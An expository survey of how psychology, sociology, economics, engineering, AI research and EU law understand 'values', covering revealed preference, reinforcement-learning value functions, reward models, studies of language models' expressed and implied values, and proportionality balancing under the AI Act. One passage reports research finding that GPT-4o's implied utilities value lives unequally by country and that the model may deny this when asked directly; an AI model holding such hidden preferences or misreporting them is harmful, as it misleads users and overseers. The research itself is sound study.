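In *Culture in Action* (1986), the American sociologist Ann Swidler argued that culture shapes what people do more through the means it gives them than through the ends they value. It gives them a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles, and they tend to pursue the goals for which they have the tools. She was arguing against the usual view that people act as they do because of their values, in which culture gives them their ends and they then look for the means to reach them.

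Her best-known example is a young man from a slum who does not try for a middle-class career. He may value education and steady work, even though observers may conclude otherwise, but have no idea how to dress for an interview, talk to a manager or make friends at college. Two young people who give the same answers on a values questionnaire can therefore lead very different lives.

Habits can also outlast the purposes they once served. Weber traced the spirit of capitalism to Protestants who worked hard and lived strictly because they were anxious about salvation. Swidler pointed out that this disciplined, individual way of working survived long after most people had stopped worrying about salvation. If ends drove conduct, the habit should have faded with the belief. But she allowed that in unsettled times, such as revolutions and religious revivals, people adopt explicit doctrines and may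 follow them quite closely.

Sociologists often infer a group's values from its behaviour. As the sociologist James Spates complained, they cannot then use those values to explain the same behaviour. If a researcher infers from people's saving that they value thrift, she learns nothing new by saying that they save because they value thrift. A questionnaire avoids this particular circularity because it measures values separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

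Other sociologists want to bring values back into explanations of action. Steinert reports Andrew Miles's argument that values shape action in many settings because they are part of how people see themselves and because they influence quick, unreflective judgements. This fits Schwartz's finding that value scores are related to behaviour. Swidler's argument is strongest against the claim that values alone explain conduct. It still allows that values help explain which of several available paths a person takes. Psychologists can add that a shared tool kit does not explain why two sisters from the same home lead very different lives.

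### Where these disciplines overlap

Steinert compares psychology, sociology, anthropology and philosophy in pairs and finds common ground among them. Many psychologists and sociologists think of values as abstract goals not tied to a particular situation. Scholars in all three social sciences have also explained values as answers to problems that every group must solve, such as how to cooperate. Psychologists and sociologists have found that people adapt their values when economic conditions change. Philosophers have contributed little on this point, with John Dewey as the main exception.

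Rokeach and the French anthropologist Louis Dumont both wrote that values form a hierarchy, but they used "hierarchy" in different senses. Rokeach meant the weights that one person gives to different values, while Dumont meant that one category can contain its own opposite, as when "man" stands both for males and for all human beings. A researcher who combined "value hierarchies" from the two literatures would be treating two different concepts as one.

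Steinert also thinks that researchers in each discipline overlook something studied in another. Psychologists tend to place values inside individuals and could learn from anthropologists how rituals and even objects carry them. Anthropologists could learn from psychologists how a child comes to hold her culture's values as her own. Psychologists also rarely separate moral values from other values. Schwartz's circle includes both justice for everyone and having a good time, and the questionnaire measures both in the same way. That is reasonable in a theory of motivation, but a team using the scores to settle an ethical question would need to separate the moral values from the rest.

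### Economics: what someone would give up

Steinert leaves economics out of the comparison, and economists use the word quite differently. To an economist, a thing's value to a person is the most they would give up to have it. If a woman would pay up to €20 for a concert ticket that costs €12, its value to her is €20, and she comes out €8 ahead by buying it. People can also give up things other than money, as the man on the video service gives up sleep when he watches one more clip at two in the morning.

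This conception explains things that questionnaires do not. Nearly everyone would say that water is more important than diamonds, yet diamonds cost far more. Economists since the 1870s have explained this by asking what people would give up for a little more of each. Most people in rich countries have all the water they need, so another litre is worth little to them. In a desert, people might give up more for water than for diamonds. An economist can also predict roughly how many people will stop driving to work if parking gets more expensive, without asking them what they believe about cars.

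Sociologists reply that what people will pay depends on what they have. A rich man may pay €500 for a wider seat on a plane, while a poor mother can pay only €50 for her child's medicine. This does not mean that the seat matters ten times as much, and most economists would agree. They would say that the figures measure what each person would trade, and that comparing the two people requires a further judgement about fairness.

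### From three choices to a ranking

In economics, a person prefers one option to another if they rank it higher. Economists often infer this ranking from the person's choices, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. The inference assumes that the person knew about both options and could have had either.

Suppose the video service offers a user two programmes at a time. He chooses a comedy over a documentary, the documentary over a football match, and the comedy over the match. These choices fit a single ranking: comedy, documentary, match. We can predict from this ranking that he will pick the comedy if the service offers him all three.

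Not every set of choices gives a ranking. The user can pick either programme in each of the three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six of them match the six ways to rank three programmes. In the other two, the choices form a circle. For example, the user may pick the comedy over the documentary, the documentary over the match, and the match over the comedy. No ranking fits these choices, because the comedy would have to rank above itself.

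If the choices are consistent, an economist can give the programmes utilities, numbers that follow the ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 5 and 4. Both sets represent the same ranking, so it makes no sense to say that the user likes the comedy twenty times as much as the documentary. Bentham and his followers used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but in modern economics a utility number need not measure a feeling.

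Economists can learn more from choices that involve risk. Suppose an economist sets the utility of the comedy at 1 and that of the match at 0, then offers the user either the documentary for certain or a gamble between the comedy and the match. The user finds the two offers equally good when the chance of the comedy is 70%. The gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their chances, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The documentary's utility is therefore also 0.7, and he should prefer a gamble with an 80% chance of the comedy to the documentary. The 0 and the 1 are still arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, and economists can't use the numbers to compare his enjoyment with his wife's.

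### The "as if" defence

Economists say they never claimed that people carry tables of utilities in their heads, as critics often assume. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't. Similarly, consumers may behave as if they maximised utility. On this view, a theory of choice is not a description of what goes on in the mind, and economists should judge it by its predictions.

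Maximising utility does not imply selfishness either, because a utility function can represent generous preferences as well as selfish ones. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), the economists James Andreoni and John Miller had people divide money between themselves and someone else, and varied how much the other person gained for each unit the giver gave up. Many participants were generous, and over 98% made choices consistent with maximising some utility function.

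The defence is less convincing when people's choices are inconsistent. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that many people preferred a bet with a good chance of a small win to a bet with a small chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, but their own 1979 experiments, designed to remove it, produced the same reversal. If people rank the bets differently depending on whether they are asked to choose or to set a price, they may not have a single ranking for their choices to reveal.

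Psychologists also reply that motives, which Spizzirri found missing from the record of people's choices, matter when circumstances change. One user keeps watching clips because he enjoys them, and a second because the next clip starts by itself. Their records look alike until the company turns off autoplay. An economist can try the change and see what happens, but a designer who wants to predict the effect needs some idea of why users keep watching.

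Economists can fairly reply that people can say sleep comes first without giving anything up for it. If a user says this but has stayed up every night for a month, his answer is weak evidence of what he will do tonight. This is also why Schwartz worked hard to show that his scores are related to behaviour. He and the economists agree that trade-offs reveal values, but he asks about goals in general, while they look at particular options on particular occasions.

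AI researchers have adopted the economists' idea of value more than other ideas of value, because many AI systems learn from people's choices between two outputs. Smart and colleagues describe revealed preference as the theory that observers can infer someone's values or goals from their behaviour. A careful economist would infer only how the person ranks the options on offer.

Some anthropologists doubt that such rankings can cover everything people care about. Steinert reports Michael Lambek's view that ethical and economic values are incommensurable in a capitalist society. A man might refuse to sell his friend's secrets at any price because he thinks putting them up for sale would be a betrayal, not because he has set a very high price on them. An economist can record that he refused every offer and predict that he will refuse the next one, but the record would look the same if he were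 holding out for more money.

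## Engineering and computer science: values as quantities and objectives

Economists put numbers on what people want so that they can predict choices, while engineers need numbers to build something and show that it works. A requirement that a car stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres on a dry road gives a brake designer a clearer target than "the car shall be safe". An inspector can also test whether the car meets it, and a buyer can use the stopping distance to compare two cars.

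Engineers argue that the same holds for values. Suppose one member of the video-service team thinks the new version respects users more than the old one, and another disagrees. They will struggle to settle it unless they agree on something to measure, such as how many users say the next morning that they wish they had stopped earlier. Writing the measure down also helps critics, because they can object to specific flaws, such as a survey that never reaches children, more easily than they can challenge a company's general promise to respect its users.

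A program that picks the next clip has to rank the clips, so it will trade users' enjoyment against their sleep at some rate, even if engineers refuse to choose one. If engineers state the rate, other people can argue about it.

Careful engineers distinguish a value from its measure. They know that a car with excellent brakes can still be dangerous, and methods such as value sensitive design and the IEEE 7000 standard help teams derive requirements from a value. But engineers and computer scientists also use "value" to name particular quantities, some of which have little to do with what people care about.

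### Value for money

In value engineering, the value of a part is what it does relative to what it costs:

value = function ÷ cost

Lawrence Miles, an engineer at General Electric, developed value engineering in the 1940s. Wartime shortages had forced American manufacturers to use substitutes, and some of these were cheaper and just as good. Miles concluded that buyers should start from the job a part has to do. In a story that value engineers still tell, the company wanted asbestos sheets, then scarce and expensive, to cover the floor under its painting line. The sheets were meant to stop dripping paint from starting a fire, and a supplier knew of a fireproof paper that would do the same job for much less. In value engineering, this counts as an increase in value because the cost fell while the function stayed the same.

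Asbestos also causes lung disease. The formula would count this only if somebody had listed the workers' health as a cost or as part of the function. Value engineers can include such effects, but they have to decide which ones to include before they can divide function by cost.

### Value as reward still to come

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward for a single step can mislead it, as when a chess player takes a pawn and loses the queen two moves later. Most such systems therefore also estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward they can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), the value function looks roughly like this:

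V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards that follow it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, given how the system chooses its actions. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the system is certain to get rewards of 1, 0 and 10, and then nothing more:

V(s) = 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 10) = 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1

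A system usually has to learn these values from experience. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the new situation, then moves its estimate for the previous situation part of the way towards that total. In the example, the rewards remaining after the first step are 0 and 10, so the value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the system has already learned this value but still estimates the first situation at 5, the total on the next trial is 1 + (0.9 × 9) = 9.1, and it raises its estimate from 5 towards 9.1.

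Teaching slides for the textbook call value systems "hedonism with foresight" and illustrate them with a car at the bottom of a valley whose engine is too weak to climb straight out. The car has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gather speed. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the top, with no discounting, so the value of any position is minus the number of steps still to go. Backing away from the goal can therefore lead to a position with a higher value.

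This calculation doesn't depend on whether it is good for the car to get out. The 9.1 in the first example is likewise a forecast of future reward, and it would be the same if the rewards were worthless or harmful. If the video service gives its system a reward of 1 for every minute watched, a user who is too tired to switch off may be in a very high-value situation. The value function takes the rewards as given, so someone has to decide separately whether minutes watched deserve a reward.

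Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate way to represent a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". The claim is reasonable, since the same method can handle both a chess game and a stranded car, but it doesn't imply that the people who set the rewards chose the right goal.

### From comparisons to "human values"

For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. It is hard to say in code what makes a reply to a bereaved customer tactful, but most people can look at two replies and say which is better. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. As Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, the usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer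 A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so a score means nothing on its own. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons they collected, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

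Like revealed preference in economics, the method measures only which of two answers a certain group of people tended to pick. The difference in scores would be the same whether a 73% chance of picking the tactful reply meant that 73 judges in 100 firmly prefer it or that every judge wavers and picks it 73% of the time.

Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers trained the language model GPT-3 in this way. The paper describes the result as matching the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's paid labellers and its own researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

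Many later writers dropped the distinction. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Many used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably, and 91% did not identify whose values they meant. The field's name probably encouraged this. Researchers were already calling their goal "value alignment" when learning from comparisons became the main way to pursue it, so it was natural to describe whatever the method learned as values. A labeller's click could then be called a "human preference" in a dataset's name and a "human value" in the introduction to someone else's paper.

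The percentages may overstate how common this is across the field. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on training with human feedback and collected others that cited them, so their sample leans towards researchers who use preferences. But these papers are also among those that newcomers are most likely to read.

Other engineers want to replace preferences with values that psychologists and philosophers would recognise, and then measure those. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a text expresses each of Schwartz's values, among others, from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support). For example, a sentence about a boy who wants to impress his parents at baseball gets a positive score for achievement.

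Several language models first rated 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. For 48% of the items, one model rated the text as supporting a value while another rated it as opposing that value. When the models instead compared texts with one another, and a formula like the one above turned the comparisons into scores, this disagreement fell to 29% and the scores agreed better with human labels. This supports the engineers' view that comparisons are easier to make reliably than ratings, though 29% is still a lot of disagreement.

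### What Claude's answers express

Researchers also try to measure the values of trained models, and many earlier studies used tests designed for people. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), working at Anthropic, studied the company's chatbot Claude in *Values in the Wild*. They define an AI value as a normative rather than factual consideration that "guides how a model reasons about or settles upon a response". If a user complains that his job doesn't match what he was promised, and Claude suggests that he reshape the role himself, they would say the answer expresses "personal agency".

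"Values in the Wild" examines 308,210 conversations with Claude in which the answer called for judgement rather than just facts, drawn from a sample of 700,000 from one week in February 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and labelled the values in them. It produced 3,307 different labels for the values Claude expressed. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others appeared mainly in particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice. In 3% of conversations, Claude strongly resisted the user's values, usually when someone wanted harmful or unethical material.

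Users' most common value was authenticity, at only 3.8%. For privacy reasons, Huang and colleagues counted only the values that users stated outright, but they inferred Claude's values from its choices as well as its words. The low figure is therefore not evidence that users care less about their values than Claude does.

Many of the labels, such as thoroughness and clarity, describe good work more than moral commitments. A second team needed a narrower list to study how models argue about moral dilemmas. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) starts from Anthropic's list but defines values as principles that guide moral judgement, and notes that Anthropic's definition is broader. Two research groups can therefore use the same list of "AI values" and mean different things by the phrase.

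Huang and colleagues say they are describing patterns in Claude's answers, and make no claim about what Claude is like inside. Similarly, a clerk's letters may be courteous because the firm insists on it, and a reader could measure that courtesy accurately without learning what the clerk cares about. The main doubt about the measurement is that a Claude model did the labelling and may have been inclined to see helpfulness in Claude's answers. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of a sample of the labels accurate. This is reassuring about individual labels, but people who are shown a label may be less likely to think of a different one.

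A follow-up in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, merged the 3,307 labels into 339. It looked for values that tended to appear together in 309,815 new conversations, spread evenly over three models and twenty languages, and found four main contrasts: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore come away with different ideas of how good it is.

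The four contrasts account for only about 15% of the variation between conversations, and the average differences between models are small. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that a Claude model again assigned the labels. Anthropic took the results' match with people's impressions of each model as a good sign, but The Decoder replies that many of these impressions were Anthropic's own, so the match is not an independent check.

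### What models choose when they have to choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the much bolder claim that value systems have already emerged in language models. Their method is close to the economists'. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question many times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

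They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher utility on that occasion wins. If x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the chance of choosing x is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

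where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. This behaves much like the formula for reward models, but the choices now come from the language model and not from human judges. Mazeika and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two, since a reward model is a training tool and need not match what the trained model goes on to choose.

The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, circular choices, which no single ranking can fit, made up less than 1% of the cases tested. Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as evidence of a value system. For them, a model's values are the utilities its choices imply, and these need not be moral or even sensible.

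Their best-known result concerns exchange rates between human lives. They asked models to choose between outcomes that saved different numbers of people in different countries, and found that utility rose roughly with the logarithm of the number saved. Suppose each country's utility is the natural logarithm of the number saved plus a constant, and one country's constant is higher by 2.3. Ten lives in the country with the lower constant match one life in the other, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. By this kind of calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

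The paper also shows how easily the senses of "value" can mix. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's utilities fit a value function in the reinforcement-learning sense, and they take a good fit as a sign that the model values some things as means to others. The terms "value systems", "instrumental values" and "value functions" appear within a few pages of each other, but only the first two refer to anything like what philosophers study.

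### The dispute over models' values

Smart and colleagues doubt that the result is surprising. Developers train models with methods that assume a single consistent scale of preference, which may explain why the models' choices fit one. But this doesn't explain the ten-to-one rate, which probably no developer wanted.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question how orderly the choices are. They argue that someone who really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then chose between every version and 30 other outcomes, twenty times each. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time, and the best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning on,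 passed 80.1%. Scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%. Reasoning raised the scores of every GPT-5.4 model they tested.

This is a strict test, because choosing a better version nine times out of twenty instead of ten is enough to fail. In 77% of the comparisons, the models still clearly tended to choose the better versions more often. So the models respond to what makes an outcome attractive, but less consistently than they would if they had a single scale of values.

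Chawla and colleagues think a model may have several scales of value. In one of their tests, models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random error around a single ranking could not explain the size of such inconsistencies, but a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues compare this to an election in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. They suggest that a model trained on the writing of millions of people may contain many conflicting systems of value.

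However, they found the same kind of inconsistency when they asked models which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on values. Evidently, something other than conflicting values can produce circular choices, and it may also do so in the moral cases.

A similar problem arises when a model estimates what someone else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay €30 for one item and €20 for another, a payment of €10 should make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to represent them. An assistant that shops for its user using such estimates could buy different things depending on how it framed the question to itself.

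Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that the choices are consistent and ask whether they affect anything else the models do. They repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

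The models could have done better work, since judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the instructions simply urged them to make an effort. They also responded to some consequences, writing worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models, when asked open questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting only states a preference, whereas writing a better essay to help a cause means acting on one. If someone ranked famine relief above every other charity but worked no harder when their work would pay for it, we might doubt how much they cared about it.

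## Law: values as foundations, rights and interests to be weighed

Lawyers can apply a value without knowing whether anybody cares about it. They ask who adopted it, what it requires in the case before them, and who has the authority to decide. To an EU lawyer, "values" may first suggest Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, under which the Union "is founded on" values that include human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, human rights and the rule of law (European Union, 2008).

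These values bind the member states because the states agreed to the treaty. Even if a survey found that most Europeans no longer valued equality, or a philosopher refuted every argument for valuing it, Article 2 would still bind the states until they changed it.

For years it was unclear whether Article 2 could be breached by itself. When the EU's Court of Justice first considered the article, in a case eight years ago, it treated another article of the treaty as giving Article 2 concrete form, according to an analysis by SIEPS, a Swedish research institute. The Court went further in April 2026, in a case about a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted access to content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment. Hungary said that the law protected children. The Court's press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026), lists breaches of the rules on trade in services, of several fundamental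 rights and of data protection law, and, for the first time, a separate breach of Article 2. Hungary could not defend the law by appealing to its national identity.

Nicolas Bauer of the European Centre for Law and Justice, an advocacy group, criticizes the judgment in *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?* (2026), arguing that the Court has made itself the arbiter of national laws on the basis of a "highly ideological interpretation of European values". Even someone who agrees that equality binds Hungary can ask whether judges or an elected parliament should decide what equality requires.

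### Privacy as a value, a right and a rule

Suppose that a company sells software for ranking job applicants and wants to know whether it puts gay applicants lower. To test this, the company needs data on applicants' sexual orientation. Privacy can enter the lawyer's advice in three ways:

- As a value, privacy is a reason to hesitate, just as equality is a reason to run the test. Neither value settles what the company should do.
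- As a right, privacy belongs to particular people, who can go to court to defend it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, though the law may limit both rights for a good enough reason.
- As a rule, privacy requires something definite. A new article in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows the company to use such data only when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Under this article, which lawmakers added through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

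Lawyers also speak of principles, which the German legal theorist Robert Alexy distinguishes from rules in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. A rule is a definitive command that people either obey or break, such as "The death penalty is abolished" in Germany's constitution. A principle requires people to realise something as far as possible, given the facts and competing principles. Freedom of expression is usually a principle in this sense, because it can conflict with a person's right to protect their reputation.

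The deletion rule spares the company some of the work of weighing privacy against equality, because lawmakers have already done it. But a rule can be unclear. For example, the company may not know how small the gap between gay and straight applicants has to be before the bias counts as "corrected". Alexy argues that the principles behind a rule become relevant again when its wording leaves such a question open.

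Legal philosophers disagree about whether judges who turn to moral values in unclear cases are still applying the law. H. L. A. Hart held that moral values belong to the law only if an accepted source, such as a treaty or a statute, makes them part of it. He thought that when these sources don't settle a case, judges have to make new law. Ronald Dworkin replied that moral principles can bind judges even if no such source adopted them. In 1889, New York judges refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Dworkin thought the judges were applying the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, which he considered already part of the law. Hart and Dworkin could agree that dignity is part of EU law, since the treaty names it, but they would disagree about whether judges are making new law when they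 decide what dignity requires in unclear cases.

### Four questions about a limit on a right

When a government limits a right, courts in Europe and many other places ask whether the limit is proportionate. They usually ask four questions, and most of these examples come from Alexy's accounts of German cases:

1. **Does the measure have a legitimate aim?** In the Hungarian case, the Court of Justice accepted that protecting children could justify some restrictions on content.
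2. **Is it suitable?** It has to help achieve the aim. German law once required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting test. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down because the test did nothing to make them better falconers.
3. **Is it necessary?** It is not if a milder measure would work equally well. Germany banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court found that a label would protect shoppers just as well.
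4. **Is the gain important enough to justify the harm to the right?** When the court considered health warnings on tobacco, it judged that they interfered only slightly with the producers' freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking were high. It called the outcome "obvious".

Judges can reject an unsuitable or unnecessary measure without deciding which right matters more, because dropping it makes somebody better off without hindering the aim. Balancing is harder because one side has to lose something.

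### The weight formula

Alexy expresses balancing as a formula. In its simplest form, it is

weight of the right = seriousness of the interference ÷ importance of the gain

He suggests scoring each side as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious, then dividing the right's score by the score for the competing side. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure fails. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the sides tie and the legislature is free to choose.

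Alexy applies the formula to a 1992 case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with freedom of expression, because it might make the magazine more timid. It judged the harm done by "born murderer" to be moderate at most, since the magazine gave many people silly descriptions as a running joke. The weight of free expression was therefore at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the damages for that phrase were unconstitutional. But the court found "cripple" humiliating and the harm serious. That gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the court let the damages for that word stand.

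The full formula also multiplies each side by the general importance of the principle and by the reliability of the factual assumptions. If these are the same on both sides, they cancel out.

Alexy's numbers serve a different purpose from the scores used to train AI, though an engineer might confuse the two. The court described the interferences in words, and Alexy assigned the numbers. Each number stands for a claim, such as "the interference with freedom of expression is serious", and Alexy says that justifying such a claim "can only be done by argument". In a 2006 judgment about police searches of computer records, the court took ten pages to justify its assessment of how serious the interference was. Someone who wants to change a 4 to a 2 has to answer the reasons given for that assessment.

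Engineers use weights as inputs to a calculation. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) discusses treating a violated right as a penalty in an AI system's planning. The penalty would be very high for important rules but still finite, so that the system could calculate with it. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a 1% chance of violating the right lowers a plan's expected score by 10 points, and the system will take that chance for an expected gain of 11. Engineers can give good reasons for choosing 1,000, but the system will apply that number even to cases they never considered, whereas a judge must assess in each case how serious the interference with the right is.

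Critics also object that "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank interferences, so dividing one by another makes little sense. This doesn't affect the simple formula, because any rising numbers give the same result. But the result of the full formula can depend on which numbers are chosen. Suppose a serious interference rests on doubtful facts, which halve its score, while a moderate gain is certain. On Alexy's scale, "serious" counts as 4 and "moderate" as 2, so each side scores 2 and they tie. If "serious" counted as 3, the score would be 1.5 against 2, and the measure would stand. Alexy doubles the numbers because he thinks rights gain strength disproportionately as interferences become more serious. Still, the example shows why the formula works better as a list of points to argue about than as a way to calculate the answer.

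### Does balancing weaken rights?

The German Federal Constitutional Court began to treat rights this way in 1958. Erich Lüth had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the most prominent film director of the Nazi period, and a Hamburg court had ordered Lüth to stop. The Constitutional Court ruled in Lüth's favor. It held that constitutional rights protect citizens against the state and also embody "an objective order of values" that affects every area of law. Since values can conflict, judges have to weigh them.

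The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to treating rights as values. He saw values as a community's shared preferences, which people can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree, whereas a legal norm binds everyone and people either comply with it or violate it. If judges treat rights as values, he argued, a right becomes something to trade against public goals such as security or economic growth. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) quotes his warning that a "fire wall" then collapses. Habermas added that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges will do it arbitrarily or follow custom without thinking.

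Alexy replies that judges do give reasons, as they did in the *Titanic* case, and that others can examine and dispute those reasons. He also denies that rights lose their protection. As interference with a right becomes more serious, the strength of the reasons needed to justify it rises even faster, and hardly anything could justify an extreme humiliation.

The reply is convincing on arbitrariness, though reasoned judgments can still differ. The lower court and the Constitutional Court disagreed about the insult "born murderer", and Alexy accepts that its classification is highly disputed. The reply is weaker on the fire wall. "Hardly anything" still allows exceptions, and some people believe that a government must never torture a prisoner, however many lives it might save. Alexy can accommodate them by giving a principle infinite weight, but then judges no longer balance it.

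Part of the dispute is about the word "value". The Constitutional Court did not use it to mean whatever Germans happened to prefer, and later spoke of "principles" instead. But Habermas and Alexy would still disagree about whether a sufficiently important public goal may override a right, even if neither used the word.

Under EU law, judges normally weigh a right against other interests, but they exempt its core, which lawyers call its "essence", from this balancing. In the Hungarian case, the Court of Justice held that the law undermined the essence of several rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Protecting children therefore could not justify the law, and the Court did not need to ask how much protection it provided.

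Other critics think balancing makes rights too strong. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's objection that balancing lets judges take over decisions that belong to parliament. Alexy answers that parliament remains free to choose whenever the two sides weigh equally, but this helps only if judges are willing to rule that they do.

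### "Union values" in the AI Act

Many governments first responded to AI with ethics guidelines. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, while supporting innovation. It bans some practices and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, rather than simply instructing developers to build "Union values" into their systems.

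According to the official explanation, the banned practices are particularly harmful, and they "contradict certain Union values and violate certain fundamental rights". For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026, lawmakers added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

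Lawmakers did the proportionality reasoning for these new bans themselves, so developers do not have to decide how much weight to give dignity. In the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers acknowledge that the bans limit freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and explain why those limits are justified. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic ones and allows those made with consent. Companies whose systems are not intended to produce the prohibited material need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

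Developers have more to decide about high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Companies may sell these systems if they keep the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition suits physical injuries, such as a hand crushed by a machine, but the severity of a partial loss of the right to a fair trial is harder to judge.

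Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that regulators can reconcile numerical measures of risk with rights if they consider severity first and weigh the harm against the system's purpose. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses a calculation method that makes its system look safer than it is. The probability of harm also depends on what one counts. If software wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand and a million people apply, its maker can report either a 0.1% risk to each applicant or a near certainty that the software will wrongly reject about a thousand people.

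### From rights to technical standards

The Act states what companies must achieve but leaves most technical detail to standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the company must still obey the law, but the burden of proof shifts in its favour.

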